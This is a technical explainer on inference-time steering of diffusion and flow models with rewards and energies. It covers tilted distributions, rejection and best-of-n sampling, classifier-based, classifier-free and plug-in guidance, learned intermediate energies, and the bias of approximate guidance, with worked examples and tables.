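# Steering diffusion models with energy functions: physical constraints, preferences and the limits of control

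## Diffusion sampling, energies and the distribution that steering aims at

A diffusion model generates samples by denoising random noise in many small steps. Diffusion models and the closely related flow models produce images and video, propose molecules and protein structures, and plan robot motions; a discrete variant generates text. Training fixes the distribution of a model's outputs, which roughly follows the training data. Users often want something narrower, such as a chemically stable molecule, a picture that matches its caption, or a path that keeps a robot arm clear of a shelf.

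One remedy is fine-tuning the network, which changes its weights. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) notes that repeated fine-tuning gets expensive as needs change, and that it may be impossible without access to the weights. Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the sampling process so that more samples meet a requirement. Much of the literature calls this inference-time or test-time alignment.

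We can judge whether a steering method works only after specifying which distribution the steered samples should follow. The standard answer builds on how an unsteered model samples.

### From noise to a finished sample

Write x₀ for a finished sample and p for the distribution it comes from. The forward process, which matters only for training, mixes x₀ with Gaussian noise. In one common version the mixture at time t is

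xₜ = aₜ x₀ + σₜ z, with aₜ = e^(−t) and σₜ² = 1 − e^(−2t),

where z is standard normal noise. At t = 0 nothing has happened to the sample. At t = T, for a moderately large T, almost none of it remains. In between, xₜ has a density pₜ that is a blurred copy of p.

The gradient of the log of this density, ∇log pₜ(x), is the score. It points from x towards nearby places where noised data are more common. Training does not need a formula for pₜ, which nobody has. *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models* (Lu, 2026) shows that the score at xₜ equals the average of −z/σₜ over all combinations of clean sample and noise z that could have produced xₜ. A network that learns by least squares to predict the noise in a noisy sample therefore learns the score.

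Sampling runs the other way, from pure noise at t = T down to t = 0. Cao, Wu and Chandramoorthy (2026), in *On the Robustness of Distribution Support under Diffusion Guidance*, set out the two usual samplers side by side. For a small step h, the deterministic one (known as DDIM) computes

xₜ₋ₕ = xₜ + h [xₜ + ∇log pₜ(xₜ)]

and the random one (DDPM) computes

xₜ₋ₕ = xₜ + h [xₜ + 2 ∇log pₜ(xₜ)] + √(2h) ξ,

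where ξ is fresh Gaussian noise. The bare xₜ in the brackets undoes the shrinking by aₜ. In the deterministic sampler all the randomness sits in the starting noise, so the same start always gives the same sample. The random sampler keeps adding noise and counts the score twice to compensate. Individual paths differ, but with an exact score and very small steps both samplers reproduce pₜ at every t, and so both end at p. A learned score and a finite number of steps make both of them slightly wrong. From here on, p means the distribution that the model actually produces.

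Partway through, the score also yields a forecast of the end result. This is the clean estimate, the average of all finished samples that could lie behind the current xₜ:

x̂₀(xₜ) = [xₜ + σₜ² ∇log pₜ(xₜ)] / aₜ.

The identity is Tweedie's formula, and it follows from differentiating pₜ. The density pₜ is a sum of Gaussian bumps, one centered at aₜx₀ for every possible x₀. The gradient of each bump at x is the bump's value there times (aₜx₀ − x)/σₜ². Adding these gradients and dividing by pₜ(x) gives the score, which is the average of (aₜx₀ − x)/σₜ² over the clean samples compatible with x. Since x̂₀ is the average of x₀ over those samples, the score equals (aₜx̂₀ − x)/σₜ², and solving for x̂₀ gives the formula.

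An average of possible samples need not be a possible sample. If a model's outputs cluster symmetrically around −2 and 2, the clean estimate at xₜ = 0 is 0, a value the model rarely produces.

### Energies, rewards and two kinds of constraint

An energy E(x) is a function that is low when a sample x meets a requirement and high when it does not. A reward is an energy with the sign flipped, r(x) = −E(x). Researchers tend to use the term "energy" in work on physics and "reward" in work on human preferences, but the mathematics is the same. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* (2026) lists prompt alignment, aesthetics, human preference and physical consistency among the qualities that rewards encode.

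A soft constraint makes violations less likely but does not exclude them. A hard constraint is a requirement that every sample must meet. The same task often admits either:

- For molecules, a soft constraint can use the computed potential energy of the atoms as E, so that strained shapes become rarer. A hard one is a yes/no test of stability, which Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, write as a reward of 1 or 0.
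- For robot motion, a soft constraint charges a trajectory for every moment it spends close to an obstacle, and charges more the closer it comes. The hard version forbids any collision.
- For images, an aesthetic score learned from human ratings is soft. Jaiswal and Farooque (2026), in *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions*, study hard tests on pixels, for example on the fraction of red ones.

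A hard constraint also fits the language of energies: let E be zero for samples that pass and infinite for samples that fail.

### The best trade between reward and closeness

The usual formulation of steering balances the reward against a penalty for departing from the model's distribution p. Without the penalty, the sampler that maximised the reward would always return the highest-scoring output and discard nearly everything else the model had learned. That would be undesirable even with a perfect reward, and most rewards only approximate what people want.

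The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a candidate distribution q,

KL(q‖p) = the average of log[q(x)/p(x)] over samples x drawn from q.

It is zero when q and p agree and positive otherwise. It is also infinite if q gives any probability to samples that p cannot produce. Writing r̄(q) for the average reward under q, the aim is to find the q that maximises

J(q) = λ r̄(q) − KL(q‖p).

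The number λ is the strength. It sets how much a unit of reward counts against a unit of divergence. (Many papers put the weight on the divergence instead and call it α or the temperature; it is then 1/λ.)

This problem has an exact solution. Let Z be the average of exp(λ r(x)) over samples from the original model, assume that it is finite, and define

q*(x) = p(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z.

For any q, log(q/q*) = log(q/p) − λr + log Z. Averaging both sides over q gives KL(q‖q*) = KL(q‖p) − λ r̄(q) + log Z, and rearranging gives

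J(q) = log Z − KL(q‖q*).

The first term does not depend on q, and the second reaches its maximum of zero only when q = q*. So q* is the unique best trade-off. It is called the tilted distribution and is usually written q*(x) ∝ p(x) exp(λ r(x)).

At λ = 0 the formula gives the original model's distribution. As λ grows, probability moves to the highest-scoring samples. Lu warns that a large λ risks collapse onto a few outputs or reward hacking, where the score rises but the samples serve its intended purpose less well. Ordinary conditioning is the special case where r(x) is the log-probability of some observation given x and λ = 1, which gives Bayes' rule. A hard constraint assigns infinite energy to samples that violate it, so the tilted distribution is p restricted to the samples that satisfy it.

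Tilting only reweights samples that the original model can produce, a set called the support. Where p(x) is zero, the target q(x) is also zero, whatever the reward. Cao and colleagues consider this useful because samples outside the support are often structurally implausible. But if no sample in the support meets a requirement, steering won't produce one that does, at any strength.

Using KL divergence is a convention. Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026), in *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, compare it with Wasserstein distance, which penalizes moving samples farther and leads to a different target distribution.

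### A worked example with two modes

Moitra and colleagues illustrate tilting with a model that can be solved by hand. Half of its samples come from a normal distribution centred at −2 and half from one centred at 2, both with standard deviation 0.7. The reward is r(x) = −0.15(x − 2)², which is highest at 2. Suppose a sample in the left mode counts as a violation.

At the centre of the left mode the reward is −0.15 × 16 = −2.4, so steering at λ = 1 would multiply the left mode's weight by roughly e^(−2.4), or 0.09. The exact factor is slightly larger, because left-mode samples nearer to 2 lose less. The Gaussian integral divides the exponent by 1 + 2 × 0.15 × 0.7² = 1.147. The left mode then keeps e^(−2.09) = 0.123 of its weight relative to the right, which is a share of 0.123/1.123, or about 11%. For twice the strength, the calculation is the same with 0.30 in place of 0.15.

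| Strength λ | Share of left mode | Centre of left mode | Average reward | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −2.00 | −1.27 | 0 |
| 1 | 11% | −1.49 | −0.26 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 2.4% | −1.09 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

No finite λ brings the share to zero, so a soft constraint permits violations even when a sampler matches its target exactly. At λ = 1, deleting the left mode would raise the average reward to −0.07, but the divergence would be log 2, about 0.69, so J would be −0.77. J is −0.65 for the tilted distribution and −1.27 for the untouched model. By the criterion that defines the target, keeping some violations is therefore better than having none. Liang and Yu note that, in practice, good average stability or performance does not rule out some highly unstable molecules or an occasional dangerous robot trajectory.

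The same holds when the reward comes from a pass/fail test. If passing earns 1 and failing earns 0, each unit increase in λ divides the odds of failure by e, about 2.7. A model that passes only 1.7% of the time needs a λ of about 8.7 to bring failures down to 1%. The reward becomes a hard constraint only when λ is infinite.

### Rejection sampling and best-of-n

In principle, adding one gradient term to each denoising step is enough to sample the tilted distribution exactly, but that term is generally intractable to compute. Two simpler methods act only on finished samples.

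The first is rejection sampling. It draws x from the model and keeps it with probability exp(λ(r(x) − R)), where R is an upper bound on the reward. Otherwise it discards x and draws again. The density of kept samples is proportional to p(x) times the probability of keeping x, so they follow the tilted distribution. Anil and colleagues call this a folklore result. The method is exact and needs neither gradients nor access to the model's internals. For a hard constraint, it keeps every sample that satisfies the constraint and discards the rest.

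The number of draws that rejection sampling needs can grow exponentially with dimension. In the two-mode example, it keeps 52% of draws at λ = 1, so each kept sample takes about 1.9 draws. If a sample instead consists of ten independent coordinates, each with this distribution, and their rewards add up, the acceptance rates multiply and each kept sample takes about 635 draws. With a hundred coordinates, it takes about 10²⁸. The coordinates of real images and molecules are not independent, but the difficulty is general. *Pliable rejection sampling* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, just locating the region where a target density is above zero can take a number of trials exponential in the dimension.

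Stronger steering also requires more computation. Madhow, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment*, analyse a version of rejection sampling that accepts or rejects proposals at every denoising step. For rewards between −1 and 1 and steering strength λ, their bound on the average number of proposals per step is e^(2λ), which is about 7 at λ = 1 and about 22,000 at λ = 5. This is a worst case, but they conclude that strong alignment with this method is computationally infeasible. Their own method sets the acceptance threshold adaptively and is no longer exact. On a two-dimensional test, it reached similar alignment with 12.5 times fewer queries to the model than rejection sampling.

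Best-of-n draws a fixed number of samples, n, scores them all and returns the best. In the two-mode example, it returns a left-mode sample almost only when all n draws land on the left, which happens with probability 1/2ⁿ. That is 12.5% for n = 3 and 3.1% for n = 5, close to the left mode's shares under tilting at λ = 1 and λ = 2. But the resulting distribution differs from the tilted one, because best-of-n also picks the draw nearest to 2 and so narrows the right mode more than tilting does.

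*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) derives that, in general, when ties have probability zero, best-of-n multiplies the density p(x) by n u(x)ⁿ⁻¹, where u(x) is the share of the model's samples that score no higher than x. Best-of-n therefore depends only on how the samples rank, so doubling every reward would change the tilted distribution but not best-of-n. Anil and colleagues describe best-of-n as the optimal trade-off between reward and divergence for a reshaped reward, a multiple of log u(x).

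Many papers had given the divergence of best-of-n sampling from the original model as log n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outcomes, like the two modes above. Its true divergence never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. They credit *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) with extending the bound to continuous outputs such as those of diffusion models. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues also showed that a best-of-n sample beats a fresh draw from the original model at most n/(n + 1) of the time.

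A variant of best-of-n comes closer to the tilted distribution by picking among the n draws at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ r). *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the variant's divergence from the tilted distribution shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the paper's example with three outcomes, plain best-of-n falls short of the optimal tradeoff until n reaches about 50.

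None of this helps when acceptable samples are rare. If a fraction f of the model's outputs pass a test, rejection sampling needs 1/f draws on average for each one it keeps. In one of Jaiswal and Farooque's image tests f was 1.7%, so each usable image would take about 59 complete runs of the sampler on average. With best-of-n, 59 draws would include a passing image only 64% of the time, and raising that to 95% would take about 175 draws. Best-of-n also returns its highest-scoring draw even when every draw has failed. *Best-of-N Guidance for Test-time Diffusion Alignment* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) attributes the inefficiency to applying the reward only after generation has finished, when it cannot make any of the draws better.

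Jaiswal and Farooque trained a small network to predict, from a partly denoised sample, the chance that the finished sample would pass, and used the network's gradient to adjust the denoising steps. Each passing image then took 53 to 55 times less computation than with rejection sampling at the 1.7% pass rate, but only 3 times less at a pass rate of 30.8%. Unlike rejection sampling, this guidance does not guarantee that every sample it returns will pass. On a set of small molecules, it raised the pass rate of a drug-likeness filter from 54.3% to 96.8%, so about one molecule in thirty still failed.

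## Adding an energy gradient to each denoising step

For a pass/fail test, the gradient of Jaiswal and Farooque's network approximates the term that would make the sampler produce exactly the tilted distribution. Every reward has such a term. Guidance methods estimate it, and they differ mainly in what they train beforehand.

### The exact guidance term

Take the tilted distribution q*(x₀) = p(x₀) exp(λ r(x₀)) / Z and add noise to it with the same forward process as before. Call the noised density qₜ. A sampler that used the score of qₜ in place of the score of pₜ would end at q*, so the task is to find how the two scores differ. By definition,

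qₜ(x) = (1/Z) ∫ p(x₀) exp(λ r(x₀)) N(x; aₜx₀, σₜ²) dx₀,

where N(x; aₜx₀, σₜ²) is the Gaussian density of arriving at x from the clean sample x₀. Bayes' rule lets us replace p(x₀) N(x; aₜx₀, σₜ²) with pₜ(x) p(x₀ | xₜ = x). The factor pₜ(x) then comes out of the integral, and what remains is an average over the finished samples that could lie behind x:

qₜ(x) = pₜ(x) E[exp(λ r(x₀)) | xₜ = x] / Z.

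Taking logs and gradients removes Z and gives

∇log qₜ(x) = ∇log pₜ(x) + ∇Vₜ(x), where Vₜ(x) = log E[exp(λ r(x₀)) | xₜ = x].

The exact guidance term is ∇Vₜ. Probabilists know this construction as Doob's h-transform, a general way of reweighting a random process by its outcome. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023) derived the formula for diffusion models in *Contrastive Energy Prediction for Exact Energy-Guided Diffusion Sampling in Offline Reinforcement Learning* and named −Vₜ the intermediate energy. Steering adds ∇Vₜ to the score wherever the score appears, which is once per step in the deterministic sampler and twice in the random one.

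At t = 0, x is itself the finished sample, so V₀ = λr and the guidance is λ∇r. Near t = T, x contains almost no information about the outcome, so the average over possible finished samples is nearly the same for every x and the guidance is close to zero. A steered run can therefore start from the same noise as an unsteered one.

Tweedie's formula gives a second way to write the term. Let x̃₀(x) be the average of the finished samples behind x when each one counts in proportion to exp(λ r). Applying the formula to qₜ and to pₜ and subtracting gives

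∇Vₜ(x) = (aₜ/σₜ²) [x̃₀(x) − x̂₀(x)].

The exact guidance therefore points from the ordinary clean estimate towards a clean estimate that favours high-reward outcomes.

### Why the reward's own gradient is not enough

One problem with the shortcut of adding λ∇r(xₜ), the gradient of the reward at the noisy sample, is that most rewards are designed for finished samples. An aesthetic score means little when the image is still mostly noise, and so does a potential energy when the molecule's atoms are still scattered at random.

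Even when a reward makes sense everywhere, its gradient at the noisy sample can be the wrong guidance. In the earlier example with modes at −2 and 2, suppose the noisy sample is at xₜ = 0, midway between them, and λ = 1. The slope of the reward there is 0.60 at every noise level, but the exact guidance is 0.16 when aₜ = 0.1, 0.89 when aₜ = 0.5 and 1.50 when aₜ = 0.8, before it falls to 0.60 at the end. The exact guidance is large in the middle of the run because a small displacement then determines which mode the sample ends in, and this affects the final reward more than the local slope indicates.

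The exact term takes a lot of computation because it averages over complete outcomes. As *Gaussian is All You Need* (2024) points out, drawing one finished sample from a given xₜ requires running all the remaining steps. With 250 steps and 100 trial completions at each, a single steered sample would need about 3 million network evaluations instead of 250. Even 100 completions may be too few, because at high strength a handful of rare, high-reward outcomes dominate the average of exp(λ r). The log of a noisy average is also a biased estimate of the log of the true average.

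### Classifiers trained on noisy data

The average is easy to learn when the aim is an image of a given class y. The reward is then log p(y | x₀) with λ = 1, and the average of p(y | x₀) over the finished images that xₜ could have come from is p(y | xₜ), the probability of the label given the noisy image. A classifier can learn this probability from noisy images with known labels.

Dhariwal and Nichol (2021), in *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, built on earlier work by Sohl-Dickstein and by Song to turn this into a practical method called classifier guidance. In their derivation, an unsteered step draws from a Gaussian with mean μ and variance Σ. If the classifier's log-probability is treated as linear over the short distance of one step, multiplying the Gaussian by the classifier's probability shifts its mean by Σ∇log p(y | xₜ) and leaves its variance unchanged. In the random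 sampler Σ is 2h, which agrees with counting the guidance term twice.

The unscaled gradient worked poorly with an unconditional model of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The classifier gave the finished images a probability of around 50% for the intended class, but they did not look like that class. Multiplying the gradient by a constant greater than 1 raised the probability to nearly 100%. The multiplier was needed because of errors in the learned networks. With a perfect classifier and score, the unscaled gradient would have been enough.

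The multiplier made the generated images less varied. At a scale of 10, the FID (a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better) improved from 26.2 without guidance to 12.0, but recall, the share of real images that fall within the range of the generated ones, dropped from 0.63 to 0.44. A model that already took the class as an input had its best FID, 4.6, at a scale of 1. At a scale of 10, its FID was 9.1 and its recall was 0.32.

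Scaling the gradient also changes the target. Dhariwal and Nichol interpret scaling by s as sharpening the classifier to p(y | x)ˢ. Zhang, Zhang and Gu (2025), in *Energy-Weighted Flow Matching for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, show that the resulting sampler is not guaranteed to reach the corresponding tilted distribution. The scaled gradient uses the average raised to the power s, (E[p(y | x₀) | xₜ])ˢ, while the exact gradient uses the average of the powers, E[p(y | x₀)ˢ | xₜ]. The two agree at s = 1. The difference is clearest when every finished image either belongs to the class or does not. Then p(y | x₀) is 0 or 1, so raising it to a power changes nothing and the target is the same for every s, but the scaled gradient keeps growing with s.

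### Classifier-free guidance

Classifier guidance needs an extra network, and an ordinary pre-trained classifier won't do because it has never been trained on noise. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, removed the classifier. They train one diffusion model on pairs of images and conditions, such as class labels, and drop the condition at random so that the network also learns the unconditional score. At each sampling step they run it with and without the condition c and combine the results:

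(1 + w) ∇log pₜ(x | c) − w ∇log pₜ(x).

By Bayes' rule, the conditional score minus the unconditional score is ∇log p(c | xₜ), the gradient that a classifier trained on noisy samples would supply. Setting the guidance weight w to 0 gives ordinary conditional sampling, and larger values push samples further towards the condition. With learned scores, the match to a classifier gradient holds only loosely, because the difference between two network outputs is not generally the gradient of any classifier.

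The method became the usual one for class-conditional models, but for some time it was unclear what it improved. In *Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models*, Jiao, Chen and Li (2025) proved that it lowers the average of 1/p(c | x), which is dominated by badly misclassified samples. It does not improve every sample. In their ImageNet test, which ran 20,000 trials at each value of w, some samples at every value ended with a lower classifier probability than their unguided counterparts.

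Classifier-free guidance cannot use an arbitrary reward because it only works with conditions the model was trained on. A reward is a function that assigns a score to a finished sample, and a trained model has no input for that score. One could score the training set and retrain the model with the score as a condition, but each new reward would require retraining.

### Evaluating the reward at the clean estimate

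Training-free guidance needs neither a new network nor labelled data. It replaces the average over all possible outcomes with the reward of a single guess, the clean estimate:

Vₜ(xₜ) ≈ λ r(x̂₀(xₜ)).

This plug-in estimate lets a reward built for finished samples score something that resembles one. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling for General Noisy Inverse Problems* (Chung and colleagues, 2022) introduced the approach, called diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), for inverse problems, where the aim is to recover an image from incomplete or noisy measurements. It extended diffusion solvers from simple linear measurements to noisy and nonlinear ones. The energy in DPS is the mismatch between the actual measurements and those the clean estimate would have produced.

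*FreeDoM* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the same method to a much wider set of energies. It used existing networks, trained on clean images to recognise faces, segment scenes or match pictures to text, to measure the distance between the clean estimate and the desired result, and took that distance as the energy.

In the notation used here, with s for the output of the score network, the method runs as follows.

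1. Draw x_T from a standard normal distribution. The cost is negligible.
2. Run the score network on xₜ to get s. This takes one forward pass, as in unsteered sampling.
3. Compute the clean estimate x̂₀ = (xₜ + σₜ² s)/aₜ. This is only arithmetic.
4. Evaluate the reward r(x̂₀). This takes one forward pass through the reward model.
5. Differentiate λ r(x̂₀) with respect to the noisy sample xₜ, keeping all weights fixed, and call the result g. The chain rule runs back through the reward model, the arithmetic of step 3 and the score network. This is the expensive step: a backward pass through both networks, with the intermediate results of their forward passes held in memory.
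6. Update the sample with xₜ₋ₕ = xₜ + h [xₜ + 2(s + g)] + √(2h) ξ. For the deterministic sampler, drop the factor 2 and the noise. This is again arithmetic.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until t = 0.

Step 5 differentiates with respect to xₜ rather than the clean estimate x̂₀, so the reward's gradient is multiplied by the derivative of x̂₀ with respect to xₜ. That derivative equals aₜ/σₜ² times the covariance of the clean samples that could have produced xₜ. This strengthens the push in directions where those samples vary widely and suppresses it where they vary little.

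The reward must have a useful gradient. A pass/fail test does not have one because its output is flat almost everywhere, and a chemistry program that returns only a number does not provide one. The plug-in estimate is also biased. In the two-mode example, at xₜ = 0 and aₜ = 0.5, it gives a push of 1.35, while the exact value is 0.89.

In practice, the strength λ is often loosely defined too. Yu and colleagues multiply the gradient by a factor that they set for each time step and call a learning rate. A sampler tuned this way has no single λ, so it is hard to specify the tilted distribution it is meant to sample from.

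Yu and colleagues' basic algorithm worked on human faces within 100 steps, but on ImageNet it often produced images with little relation to the condition. They attribute this to ImageNet's wider range of images, which makes it easier for the direction of the unconditional score to diverge from the guidance. To fix this, they add one step's worth of noise back and repeat the step several times, and each repeat requires another backward pass. They do this only in the middle of the run, because early clean estimates are too blurred to guide the process and late ones barely change.

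Researchers still use DPS. *Diffusion Graph Posterior Sampling for Nonlinear Inverse Problems* (2026) applies it to electrical impedance tomography, which reconstructs the inside of an object from electrical measurements at its surface. Much of the later work tries to make DPS more efficient or more accurate. *Gaussian is All You Need* warns that the approximation may become inaccurate at high noise and that differentiating through the network can add significantly to the time and memory needed. *Efficient Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Noisy Inverse Problems* (2025) uses a different estimator, based on the most probable clean image, in a sampler similar to DDIM.

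When the measurements are linear, a sampler can work without a reward gradient. *Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM* (2026) splits the image into independent directions according to how strongly the measurements respond to each. In directions where the signal is strong enough relative to the noise, the sampler inserts the observed value with the right amount of noise added. In the others, it relies on the diffusion model. The method has theoretical support and scored best on at least two of four metrics in every task tried. However, it depends on linear structure, which aesthetic scores and collision penalties lack.

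### Learning the intermediate energy

If training a network is acceptable, the exact term can be learned for any reward. The simplest approach is to train the network by least squares to predict the final reward from xₜ, and Diffuser, a planning system for robots, used guidance of this kind. But least squares converges to the average reward, λE[r(x₀) | xₜ], which is lower than Vₜ whenever the outcome is uncertain, because Vₜ gives good outcomes extra weight.

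Lu and colleagues replaced least squares with a comparison, which they call contrastive energy prediction. Their method takes K clean samples and gives each a target share proportional to exp(λ r). It then adds noise to all of them, and the network assigns a number f to each noisy version. The method converts these numbers to shares proportional to exp(f) and trains the network to match the targets. With two clean samples at −2 and 2 in the earlier example, the targets at λ = 1 are 8% and 92%. At low noise the two samples are still distinguishable, so the network learns a difference in f of about 2.4, which is the difference in reward. At high noise the network cannot distinguish them, and the values of f move closer together, as Vₜ does.

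Both the shares and the gradient depend only on differences between values of f, so the network never has to learn the unknown constant Z. Lu and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and network capacity, the gradient of f is exactly ∇Vₜ. The proof covers a version of the loss with unnormalised labels, exp(λ r). The version they recommend for numerical stability divides these labels by their sum within each group of K, which adds a bias that shrinks as K grows. Training also fixes the strength, so multiplying the learned gradient by a constant afterwards brings back the error of scaled classifier guidance.

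### Results in offline reinforcement learning

The main tests were in offline reinforcement learning, which trains a controller only from a fixed log of past behaviour. Estimates of an action's value are unreliable far from the logged actions, so a common objective is to maximise the estimated value minus a KL penalty for departing from the log. This is the same trade-off as J(q), and the best controller is the logged behaviour tilted by exp(λ Q(s, a)), where Q estimates the total future reward of taking action a in state s.

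Lu and colleagues trained a diffusion model to imitate the logged actions, a second network to estimate Q and a third to estimate the guidance. Training the guidance network requires comparing several actions for the same state, but the log has only one, so they sampled the others from the diffusion model.

The experiments used D4RL, a standard benchmark. In its locomotion tasks, simulated robots must move forward as fast as possible, and in its AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. Among the baselines, Diffusion-QL trains a diffusion model to produce actions with high Q and then chooses among 50 candidates. SfBC draws 32 candidates from a model of the logged behaviour and picks one at random, with higher-Q candidates more likely to be picked. Decision Diffuser uses classifier-free guidance, and IQL does not use diffusion.

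| Method | Candidates per action | Locomotion average | AntMaze average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | 1 | 86.6 | 78.3 |
| Diffusion-QL | 50 | 86.3 | 25.8 |
| Diffusion-QL without choosing | 1 | 75.6 | 26.5 |
| SfBC | 32 | 75.6 | 74.2 |
| Decision Diffuser | 1 | 81.8 | – |
| Diffuser | 1 | 75.3 | – |
| IQL | 1 | 76.9 | 63.0 |

On locomotion tasks, guidance with a single candidate matched another method that needed 50. The guided controller's advantage was clearest in the largest mazes, where it scored 66.6 and 64.8, compared with 59.3 and 45.5 for SfBC. But SfBC did better on one of the small mazes, scoring 85.3 to 74.4.

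It is harder to say how much of this comes from exact guidance. Diffuser, which uses least-squares guidance, scored 11 points lower on locomotion, but it also differs in other ways, such as using 100 denoising steps instead of 15. In a two-dimensional test that compared the guidance formulas more directly, the contrastive method came closer to the target than least squares or the plug-in estimate, especially at high guidance strength.

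On ImageNet, the contrastive method did about as well as classifier guidance, with an FID of 4.74 against 4.59 on a class-conditional model. In theory they should perform equally, since both are exact for a class label at λ = 1. Lu and colleagues also steered images towards red, green or blue with a reward computed from the hue of each pixel. Classifier guidance has no natural way to do this, because there is no set of classes.

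### Learning the steered score directly

More recent methods drop the separate guidance network. In energy-weighted flow matching and its diffusion counterpart, Zhang and colleagues keep the usual training loss but multiply each sample's error by exp(λ r(x₀)), normalised. This has the same effect as training on data from the tilted distribution, so the network learns the guided score ∇log qₜ directly. For flow models, which learn a velocity instead of a score, the same weighting gives the exact steered velocity.

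Sampling then requires no gradients. Producing an action took 56 milliseconds with the diffusion version and 27 milliseconds with the flow version, compared with 75 milliseconds for the method of Lu and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues also report better performance on various D4RL tasks, but the averages do not support a general advantage. Their two versions average 86.2 and 86.3 on locomotion, compared with 86.6 for Lu and colleagues. The individual AntMaze scores average 75.6 and 70.6 for the two versions, compared with 78.3 for Lu and colleagues.

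Strictly speaking, this is retraining rather than steering, and each new reward or strength needs another round of training. When λ is large, a few high-reward samples carry most of the weight in the loss. To reduce this problem, Zhang and colleagues train at a moderate λ, draw new samples from the resulting model, weight those samples and train again. Each stage adds another λ to the total strength.

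Jiao and colleagues keep the original model and train a second score network on the reward-weighted data. At each step they combine the two:

(1 − w) ∇log pₜ(x) + w ∇log qₜ(x).

The difference between these scores is ∇Vₜ, so this amounts to classifier-free guidance with a reward in place of the condition. Setting w = 0 gives the original model, and w = 1 gives the tilted distribution. Users can change w without retraining, but each step requires two network evaluations. Other values of w do not in general give a tilted distribution of strength wλ, for the same reason that scaling a classifier's gradient does not in general give the intended distribution.

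Jiao and colleagues prove that, with exact scores and vanishingly small steps, any positive w raises the expected value of exp(λ r) from any starting noise. The gain grows with the squared difference between the two scores along the path. A higher expected value of exp(λ r) does not guarantee a higher expected value of r, and the theorem does not limit how far the samples drift from the original model.

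Their experiments show this drift. With modes at −1 and 1 and a reward that peaks at 2, large values of w gathered the samples around 2, far from where the original model puts most of its probability. On a two-dimensional spiral, a large w placed nearly every sample inside the rewarded strip. Both reward experiments used synthetic data, and the first used exact formulas for the scores, so they don't show how well the method works with learned scores on images or molecules.

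## Why approximate gradient guidance misses its target

In Jiao and colleagues' experiments, samples drifted because the user had chosen a large w, but training-free guidance drifts at every strength because its plug-in estimate is biased. Dandapanthula and Boffi (2026), in *Are we really tilting?*, calculated this bias in cases simple enough to solve by hand. They found that even with a perfect score, a perfect reward and vanishingly small steps, samples bunch too tightly around the reward's peak and tend to stay in whichever mode they were already moving toward.

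Their version of the plug-in estimate draws k guesses of the finished sample from p(x₀ | xₜ) and averages over those instead of over all possible outcomes:

Vₜ(xₜ) ≈ log[(1/k) Σ exp(λ r(x₀⁽ⁱ⁾))].

With k = 1, the log and the exponential cancel, which leaves λ times the reward of a single random guess. The sampler draws a new guess at every step, so with small enough steps the randomness averages out and only the bias remains. DPS uses the clean estimate as its one guess. For a normal distribution and a quadratic reward, the random guess and the clean estimate give the same average guidance, so the results for k = 1 also apply to DPS.

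### A normal distribution with a quadratic reward

Suppose the model's samples follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, and the reward is r(x) = −(x − b)², which peaks at b. The tilted distribution is then also normal. Exact steering moves the mean a fraction

2λv / (1 + 2λv)

of the way from μ to b and leaves a variance of v/(1 + 2λv). Dandapanthula and Boffi proved that one-sample plug-in guidance instead moves the mean a fraction

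√(πλv) e^(−λv) erfi(√(λv))

of the way and leaves a variance of v e^(−2λv). Here erfi(u) is 2/√π times the integral of e^(s²) from 0 to u. For v = 1 the formulas give:

| Strength λ | Mean shift, exact | Mean shift, plug-in | Variance, exact | Variance, plug-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 33% | 42% | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 67% | 108% | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 89% | 121% | 0.11 | 0.0003 |

At λ = 1 the plug-in mean has already gone past the point where the reward is highest, as it does whenever λv exceeds about 0.85. The overshoot peaks at about 128% when λv is near 2.3 and then slowly shrinks. The plug-in variance stays too small, because it falls exponentially with λ while the correct variance falls only like 1/λ.

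The exact guidance term shows where the error comes from. Let wₜ be the variance of the finished samples that are still possible given xₜ. It starts near v, when xₜ is almost pure noise, and reaches zero at the end of the run. For this reward,

∇Vₜ(x) = −2λ x̂₀′(x) [x̂₀(x) − b] / (1 + 2λwₜ),

where x̂₀′ is the derivative of the clean estimate. Plug-in guidance has the same numerator but lacks the denominator, so it pushes too hard while the outcome is still uncertain. At λ = 1 and v = 1 the first pushes are three times too strong.

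We can recover both variances from this. Let c = 1 − wₜ/v, which rises from 0 to 1 during the run. Compared with an unsteered run, plug-in guidance lowers the log of the variance by 2λv per unit of c, or 2λv in total. With the denominator included, the total reduction is the integral of 2λv/(1 + 2λv(1 − c)) from c = 0 to c = 1, which is log(1 + 2λv).

The overshoot has a related cause. At high noise, the clean estimate stays close to the model's mean even after guidance has moved xₜ a long way, so the plug-in term keeps pushing xₜ as long as the estimate falls short of b. As the noise decreases, the same displacement of xₜ corresponds to a clean estimate beyond b, and the remaining steps pull the estimate only part of the way back.

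### More guesses, or a damped strength

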